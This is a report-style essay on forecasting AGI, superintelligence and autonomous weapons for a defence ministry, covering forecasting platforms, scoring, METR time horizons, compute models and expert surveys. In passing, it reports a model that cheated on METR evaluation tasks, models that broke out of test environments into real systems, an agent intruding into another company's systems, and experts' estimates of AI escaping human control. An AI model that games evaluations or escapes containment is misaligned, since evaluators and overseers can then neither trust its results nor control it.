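The October 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was badly wrong, and it preceded the invasion of 2003. The National Intelligence University lists it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. After this failure, Congress passed a law in 2004 that had reviewers check whether agencies expressed uncertainty properly, and the 2007 standards told analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it. A clearer explanation would not have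 corrected the judgement about Iraq, but readers could have seen how little evidence supported it.

### What reaches the minister

Any number in the draft may be removed at the last stage. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by someone who has worked with ministers, warns that a private office or senior official will probably send a raw percentage back as too technical. It adds that some of those ministers could not read a graph properly. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones.

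Mellers and colleagues describe a case in which leaving out a number may have mattered. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30 per cent chance of success, but they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy reportedly took it as more encouraging. Nobody can know whether "30 per cent" would have stopped the invasion, but it would have been harder to misread.

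The Canadian practice is encouraging for a ministry considering publication, because a number that analysts already keep in an internal version takes very little work to publish. Officials may have other reasons for leaving it out.

### Scanning, scenarios, experts and war games

Analysts have several ways of thinking about the future before they settle on a probability, and most of these do not produce one.

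Horizon scanning is a broad search for early signs of change. The Joint Intelligence Organisation gives the example of identifying and monitoring countries at risk of instability. For autonomous weapons, a scanner might look for new military units, unusual chip orders or changes in how an army trains its drone pilots. Scanning helps the ministry notice a question early, but a long list of signs is a poor guide to how likely the event is, because people who look for signs of something usually find them.

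Analysts also tend to argue about only one future, and scenarios help with that. The watchpoints in *Global Strategic Trends* could serve as indicators for a forecast. An analyst could estimate the probability of autonomous drone attacks under each of its five routes and, if the ministry gave a probability for each route, weight the estimates accordingly. But a detailed story can feel likelier than a bare one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. A scenario that requires three independent events, each with a 50 per cent chance, has only a 12.5 per cent chance of happening.

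Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgements in an organised way. In the stricter versions, each expert gives a probability and reasons in private, reads the others' anonymous answers, and then revises. In March 2024 the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office commissioned a looser exercise, RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. In one month the researchers reviewed about 200 publications chosen from 1,500, interviewed more than 50 people from government, companies and universities, and drew on seven workshops or webinars. They counted the "potentially catastrophic" risks of any future AGI among the most critical they had examined. But RAND Europe's summary gives no probability that AGI will arrive by any date. The researchers could have asked each interviewee for a percentage at little extra cost.

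In a war game, players act as commanders or governments in an invented crisis, and umpires decide the results of their moves. A game could show that officers hand targeting to software sooner than they expected to, perhaps because jamming has cut off their drone pilots. If this happened in six games out of ten, that would not make its probability in a real war 60 per cent, because the designers chose the crisis and the players had nothing to lose. War games are better for finding reasons a forecaster has missed than for estimating probabilities.

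### Internal forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms produce numerical probabilities. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60 per cent. The US analysts traded points because money would have created conflicts of interest. However, the Lowy Institute cites analysis that prediction markets on subjects other than sport are more accurate when people trade cash.

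*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market. Almost nobody used the results. One interviewee guessed that 10 to 20 finished assessments had ever cited the market. Its funding ended in 2020.

IARPA, the research agency that serves American intelligence, also ran a public competition from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams tried to collect the most accurate probabilities from volunteers, who typed in a percentage instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Intelligence agencies circulated its training material, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of a finished report that used forecasts collected this way.

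Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how a new forecasting scheme could become permanent. Sixty per cent of the answers mentioned bureaucratic politics, for example that analysts had built careers on their expertise and gained nothing from a crowd's opinion. Fifty-six per cent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent a lack of awareness that forecasting platforms were accurate. Only 8 per cent mentioned difficulty of use or opaque methods. Most interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, so they may have viewed the platforms more favourably than their colleagues did. But their answers suggest that a new website would not be enough to get a ministry to use forecasts.

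Britain started its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the extent of Arctic sea ice, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 took part regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. The Economist noted that forecasters had to use only public information. This makes the results easier to publish, because they are unlikely to reveal a secret source.

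In February 2023 the American platform INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would put identical questions on science and technology to their forecasters and compare the answers. This was promising for AI, because a gap between two crowds answering the same question can't come from different definitions. But Cosmic Bazaar has since closed. Sasha Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries* that its work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, welcomed news that the American National Intelligence Council would try a forecasting platform again, but Ingber describes the American programme as shut. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes another platform, with forecasts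 built into the briefings that officials already receive.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual test of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 70 per cent:

> If the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
>
> If it does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower score is better, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Because the errors are squared, analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes there is a 70 per cent chance and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 90 per cent to sound decisive raises that to 0.25, because the penalty for being wrong grows faster than the reward for being right.

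The Good Judgment Project used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared gap for the event happening to the squared gap for it not happening, which doubles the scores to 0.18 and 0.98. A Brier score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was used. The difficulty of the questions also matters, since a forecaster can score almost perfectly by predicting no rain in the Sahara.

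### How accurate the analysts have been

Mandel and Barnes had an unusual chance to score real intelligence forecasts, which 15 Canadian analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Outside experts judged whether each forecast event had happened. One forecast, for example, gave two countries a one in ten chance of deciding to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

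Of 1,514 forecasts, 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent, and the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was giving probabilities too close to 50 per cent. Their forecasts would have matched events much better with every 75 per cent changed to 90 and every 25 per cent changed to 10. They were most underconfident on the questions that were hardest or mattered most to policy.

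These results are impressive, but they leave out the vaguest forecasts. About 16 per cent of the unit's forecasts used words such as "could" instead of a number, and a fifth of the numerical ones had unclear outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes added the unclear cases, the Brier score rose to 0.090, and when they counted the vague words as 50 per cent, it rose to 0.097, which is still good. In a later paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. Again the analysts did well but were too cautious, and their success did not seem to be due mainly to easy topics.

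The Good Judgment Project tested volunteers on questions that IARPA had picked to be difficult. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4 per cent sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3 per cent of the time. They were more overconfident when they felt certain, as answers they gave a 100 per cent chance came true only 84 per cent of the time.

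The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour of training in probability or none. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for trained people in teams. People who rated themselves as experts on a question were not noticeably more accurate. A ministry could copy the training and the teams fairly cheaply.

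The project also improved how it pooled forecasts. It averaged log-odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters, and then usually pushed the result closer to 0 or 100 per cent, because several people with different pieces of evidence know more together than any one of them does. Multiplying the log-odds by an invented factor of 1.5, for example, would turn the three agencies' 29 per cent into 21 per cent. The project estimated its own factor from past questions, and Mellers and colleagues report that 86 per cent of its pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent.

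It is less clear whether crowds beat intelligence reports. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project beat the classified prediction market by 25 or 30 per cent, which AI Impacts takes to mean a lower Brier score. The result is striking because the project's forecasters had no access to secrets, but it compares them with analysts trading points in a market rather than with finished intelligence assessments.

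Samotin and colleagues say that the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than traditional reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, doubts this. In the study behind the claim, five analysts read reports written in ordinary prose and estimated the probability each report implied on 99 questions. The market's Brier score was 0.188, against 0.252 for the analysts' readings of the reports (lower is better). But the same analysts' own forecasts, made alone before they read the reports, scored 0.194, about as good as the market. Mandel thinks the analysts' own opinions influenced how they read the reports. The reports may have been poor forecasts, or the analysts may have misread good ones, and nobody can tell which because the reports contained no numbers. This is a good argument for putting numerical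 probabilities in reports, even if the public never sees them.

### One-off technological events

These studies provide little evidence of how well analysts would forecast AGI, most obviously because they covered much shorter periods. The Canadian forecasts were for events up to about a year away, and the Good Judgment Project's questions were open for 114 days on average and 549 at most. A forecast for 2035 made in 2026 is nine years ahead. The project's forecasters became more accurate as a question's closing date approached, and their most confident forecasts were worst when made early.

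Base rates are also harder to find. The Lowy Institute contrasts intelligence questions with a pack of cards, in which anyone can count the hearts. Mellers and colleagues reply that people can forecast unique events, and their tournament partly supports this. Elections differ, but there have been enough of them for a forecaster to learn how often incumbents lose. An analyst could compare AGI with electricity, the atomic bomb or earlier predictions about AI, and would get a different answer each time. The methods researchers use to estimate dates for AGI are largely attempts to work around the lack of a clear base rate.

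The Good Judgment Project also relied on feedback from hundreds of resolved questions, which allowed it to identify the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. It used the same feedback to estimate how far to move its pooled forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. A forecast of whether AGI will arrive by a given date produces only one result, and the ministry may have to wait ten years for it. Until then, it can only choose people who were good at predicting other things.

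Forecasts of very unlikely events are hard to evaluate. IARPA rejected questions that it thought had less than a 10 per cent or more than a 90 per cent chance, because they were too easy, but a defence ministry can't ignore such questions. It might need to know whether the chance of superintelligence within two years is 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent, since a tenfold difference could justify very different preparations. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time, the two forecasts score 0.0009 and 0.000009, and it would take a great many similar questions to show which forecaster was better.

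Even a large number of questions about AI might not be enough, because a forecaster's errors on them would tend to go in the same direction. A forecaster who misjudges an election in Kenya may still be right about a ceasefire in Yemen. But one who is wrong about how fast AI research is speeding up will probably be wrong about AGI, cyber weapons and autonomous command together. Colleagues who share the assumption will probably make the same errors, so pooling their forecasts would not help.

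Forecasts of autonomous weapons should suffer less from these problems, at least over a year or two. Armies have introduced many earlier weapons, so analysts have past cases to count. A ministry could also ask its analysts every few months whether a named army will authorise a particular drone mode, then score their answers to find out who is good at such questions. Those scores would give it much less reason to trust the same analysts on superintelligence.

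## How dates for AGI and superintelligence are estimated

A ministry that wanted a date for AGI would have to borrow its methods from AI researchers and professional forecasters. They extend trends in what AI can do, calculate how much computing power AGI would need, survey experts, or collect forecasts on public platforms. People who use one method usually know the results of the others, so agreement among several methods on the early 2030s is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

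### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, devised the time-horizon measure that the Chief of the Defence Staff cited in June. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cyber security, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

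> p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of about two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

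In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That is two working days. A ministry might want to know when a model will manage tasks of 160 hours, roughly a month's work for one person:

> Doublings needed: log₂(160 ÷ 16) = 3.3
>
> At five months per doubling: 3.3 × 5 = 17 months
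>
> At eight months per doubling: 3.3 × 8 = 27 months

Counting from March 2026 gives a date of August 2027 or June 2028. This result depends almost entirely on the inputs, as other starting points and targets show.

| Starting time horizon | Target | Doublings | Wait at five months each | Wait at eight months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 160 hours | 3.3 | 17 months | 27 months |
| 8.5 hours | 160 hours | 4.2 | 21 months | 34 months |
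| 55 hours | 160 hours | 1.5 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 3 hours (80% success) | 160 hours | 5.7 | 29 months | 46 months |
| 16 hours | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 35 months | 56 months |

The figures of 8.5 and 55 hours are the two ends of METR's 95 per cent interval for Mythos. The three-hour figure applies if a model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best models reached three hours in April. A commander would probably want a success rate above 80 per cent. In the last row, the target is a working year.

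METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. Only five take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. So the 160-hour mark was either well over a year away or already passed. A ministry that published a forecast of "160 hours by the end of 2027" would need somebody to build a test that could show whether it came true.

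### What the trend assumes

Every row in the table assumes a constant doubling time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Progress has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes forecasts for 2026 that already looked too cautious a month after the researcher made them. The long-run trend had pointed to a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos nearly reached that in March.

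The doubling time could lengthen again. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's January revision, attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. Companies had been spending little on this and could increase that spending quickly, but the post forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of their computing budgets. The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If the next doubling took five months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 50 months. METR found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

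The hardest assumption to defend is that software tasks represent all other work. METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, whereas most jobs involve other people and produce results that no program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the time horizon for planning a military campaign were a hundred times shorter than the one for software, it would need 6.6 more doublings to reach the same length, which adds 33 months at the faster rate and 53 months at the slower one.

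The measured time horizon depends on the test, even among technical tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, using a separate set of machine-learning problems, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, much like METR's recent figures. But it put Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos, at 38 hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people were wrong to cite METR's work as proof of AGI within five years, because it showed little about AGI beyond counting against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has sped up since then, but the objection still holds. A time horizon of 160 hours is not AGI under any definition proposed by members of Congress, and nobody has shown what time horizon would qualify.

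### The fall in the doubling time for cyber tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's method to hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

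Some of the fall in doubling time may come from the choice of period. AISI measured the 4.7 months from late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, while its earlier report followed cyber tasks back to early 2023. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Both pairs of figures show a real acceleration, but probably a more gradual one than a drop from eight months to 4.7 in one winter.

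AISI acknowledges that only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, that few people have attempted those for comparison, and that Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI leaves out.

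AISI wrote that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction". Burnham nevertheless drew on the doubling times in his November warning to MPs, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That was reasonable, since a trend is some evidence about the future. But a forecast also needs an estimate of how likely the trend is to continue, and nobody in government has published one.

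### Computing power and automated research

Another way to get a date is to ask how much computing power AGI would take. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra did this in a report known as Bio Anchors, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits. Cotra made five guesses at the computation needed to train an AGI, some based on the human brain, and took a weighted average. Cotra then projected how fast the supply would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. The date follows from a division:

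> Years to AGI = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) ÷ log(growth per year)

If AGI needs a million times more computation than the largest training run so far, the wait is about 13 years if the effective supply triples every year and 6 years if it grows tenfold every year. An error by a factor of ten in the guess about the brain's computation changes the wait by two years in the first case and one in the second. The growth rate therefore matters as much as the guess about the brain, which got most of the attention.

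Cotra first put the median date in the 2050s and later moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's report was right about nearly everything except the date, which was perhaps twenty years too late. Cotra correctly expected bigger computers to drive progress when many critics did not.

In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to the calculation, in which better AI does more of the research and so even better AI arrives sooner. The median moved from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also includes such a loop in its model. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the pace of unaided human researchers, and AI doubles that pace every year. The first three years bring one, two and four years' worth of progress, and the remaining three years' worth takes less than five months. Whether progress speeds up like this depends on bottlenecks. For example, AI can write the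 code for an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment may still take a month on thousands of chips.

There is now some direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. It found that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

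METR's overall estimate was that progress was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, a wider range than the index gave. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because the polls were informal and asked about individual speed rather than the company's. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's team disagreed on some points. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

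The estimate was only about 1.7 without Anthropic's unreleased models. The commentator Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone who saw only public models could think there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no general change of pace. A defence ministry that relies on published test scores would therefore be using out-of-date information.

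Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Companies may differ in how well they use AI, and each measures progress with its own index. I would be wary of any forecast that based its estimate of AI's speed-up on a single laboratory.

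### A survey of national security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked people who might have to act on such forecasts to make their own. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 of them. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. It collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in interviews. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

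The survey defined AGI-like systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains", and ASI-like (artificial superintelligence) systems as those that significantly surpass people in all domains. "All" is a stricter test than the "most" in Senator Rounds's bill.

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AGI-like systems. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2032. Sixty-three per cent of respondents expected such systems by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035. The median year for the move to ASI-like systems was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never happen. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. About a quarter of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause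 a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

The respondents were experienced, but they were not a random sample of their profession. IST acknowledges that its networks probably over-represent people who think AI matters, and 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili's remark that the survey opened just after Mythos appeared. It closed just before the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems.

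Seventeen respondents gave years that were out of order, such as a year for 90 per cent probability that was earlier than their year for 50 per cent. IST kept their middle estimates and dropped the others. This is weak evidence that even senior officials may need some training before a ministry asks them for probabilities.

### Why 63 per cent of respondents is not a 63 per cent chance

In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents gave 2032 or earlier as their best guess for when AGI would arrive. That figure does not measure how sure they were, so a newspaper would be wrong to report it as "a 63 per cent chance of AGI by 2032".

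Two groups of 100 experts could both produce the headline that 63 per cent of experts expect AGI by 2032, even if their average estimates were far apart. In one group, 63 people might put the chance of AGI by then at 51 per cent and the other 37 at 10 per cent, which averages 36 per cent. In the other group, 63 might put it at 95 per cent and 37 at 45 per cent, which averages 77 per cent.

IST asked each respondent for three years, so its analysts could fit a curve to each person's answers and pool the curves to get an actual probability for each date. They present this only as a complement to the raw answers, because the result depends on the shape of curve they chose.

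The 33 per cent figure for loss of control is different because it is the median of the probabilities that respondents gave. People can still misread it. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but at least half of them had put the chance at 33 per cent or lower.

It is also unclear what would count as AI operating outside human control. In July and August 2026 several companies disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real systems. Some respondents might count these incidents, while others might count only a system that nobody could switch off. Without resolution criteria, people who answered 15 per cent and 75 per cent may have been imagining different events.

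### Platforms, markets and AI forecasters

A ministry could also put its question to a public forecasting platform. Metaculus, where people post probabilities and are scored for accuracy, has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite that question as evidence that professional forecasters broadly agree with their respondents about timing. But "weakly general" sounds like a much easier test than human-level ability in all domains, so if the forecasters give the same date for the first as the respondents give for the second, the two groups disagree about timing.

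Prediction markets are also harder to interpret for distant events, because their prices reflect interest rates as well as beliefs. Somebody who buys a contract on AGI by 2035 may tie up money for nine years when it could usually earn a return elsewhere.

AI systems have recently made forecasts much cheaper. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems probably matched the best human forecasters on that test. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A ministry could now get an AI's answers to hundreds of questions a day for less than it would pay a team of people to answer one.

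The contest questions resolved within months, though, much like those the Good Judgment Project's volunteers answered. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to find out how the machines' accuracy declines on less ordinary questions. One kind is the conditional forecast, which gives the chance of one event if another happens. Ministers would want many of these, such as how far a year's pause in training by the leading companies would delay AGI.

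### What the Pentagon heard in 2017

In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported on AI and AGI. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes the report as saying there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. The group thought AGI received more attention than its size and success as a field justified. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, it also thought existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

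Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph. By 2026, models built on the same design were completing two-day software tasks. That September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

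JASON was arguably right about the signs visible in January 2017. It made no forecast, so nobody can score its accuracy. But a planner who read the report would reasonably have put AGI aside for a decade, and ITPro, in its headline, presented the lack of signs at the time as a firm conclusion about the future. A forecast such as "we see a 10 per cent chance of systems that do most desk work by 2030" would have been harder to misuse, and readers could have tracked any revisions JASON made to it.

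The report has held up better on other points. It warned that AI research had neglected reliability and that engineers had no established way to verify neural networks, and it called this a potential roadblock to using them in weapons. It also predicted that each success in AI would shift the boundary between AI and AGI, and people still disagree about where that boundary lies.

### How recent forecasts turned out

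In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had published forecasts of his own, checked 18 months of predictions against events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
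|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
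| AI researchers: AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The estimate of 2054 was the median in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, however, events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, making it one of the more accurate predictions.

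Most rows of this table test the same belief, that the faster progress of 2024 would fade, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. Todd made that mistake too, and says his forecasts improved after he corrected it at the end of 2025. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

Other checks have found forecasts to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for that year with the results. Forecasters expected a top score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 points too low, an error that would be especially serious for a defence ministry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts that 352 AI researchers had made in a survey about six years earlier. It judged that, across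 all 32 milestones taken together, they had got the pace of progress "just right".

Earlier forecasters often expected advances too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A ministry therefore shouldn't move every estimate earlier just because recent ones were too late, especially as many forecasters have already moved theirs.

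### The case for later dates

Some researchers who accept all this evidence still expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil, who is known for late forecasts, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A minister told only the 2040 median would not learn of this earlier possibility, which most affects next year's budget.

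Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, time horizons and mathematics scores measure the abilities that are improving fastest, and dates extrapolated from them will be too early for open-ended work such as diplomacy or command.

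If they are right, a ministry needs at least two forecasts, including one for when AI reaches a given capability and one for when the army can use it. A model could match human experts in a laboratory in 2031, but an army might still need years to rewrite its procedures, clear its data for use and train its officers. The first date depends mostly on a few companies, and the second depends largely on the ministry itself.

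## Forecasting autonomous weapons when the ministry also decides

The Pentagon intends to have a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, working by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives this date. A Pentagon analyst who gave the command a 90 per cent chance of opening on time would largely be predicting what colleagues will do, and those colleagues could help the prediction come true. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the laws the Pentagon wants. The Pentagon would presumably also decide when the command was working.

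A defence ministry has much more influence over autonomous weapons than over AGI, which private companies are trying to build. It pays for the weapons, tests them, writes the rules for them and gives the order to use them. But it doesn't control everything. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the special buying powers that the Pentagon wants may need legislation.

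### Prediction and intention

Three invented sentences show what a ministry would have to keep apart:

> There is a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, a rival will field drones that pick out and attack crewed vehicles without a person approving each target. There is an 80 per cent chance that such a drone will pass a realistic trial by then. We will not field one unless a rival does so first.

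Anybody could score the forecasts about the rival and the trial in 2031, but the sentence about what "we" will do is a policy, which ministers can keep or break. Different people should also write these statements. Intelligence analysts study rivals, while engineers and testers know most about what the machines can do. Intelligence analysts usually avoid forecasting their own government's decisions, because if one published a 50 per cent chance that the minister would approve a weapon, readers would wonder whether it was a leak or a guess.

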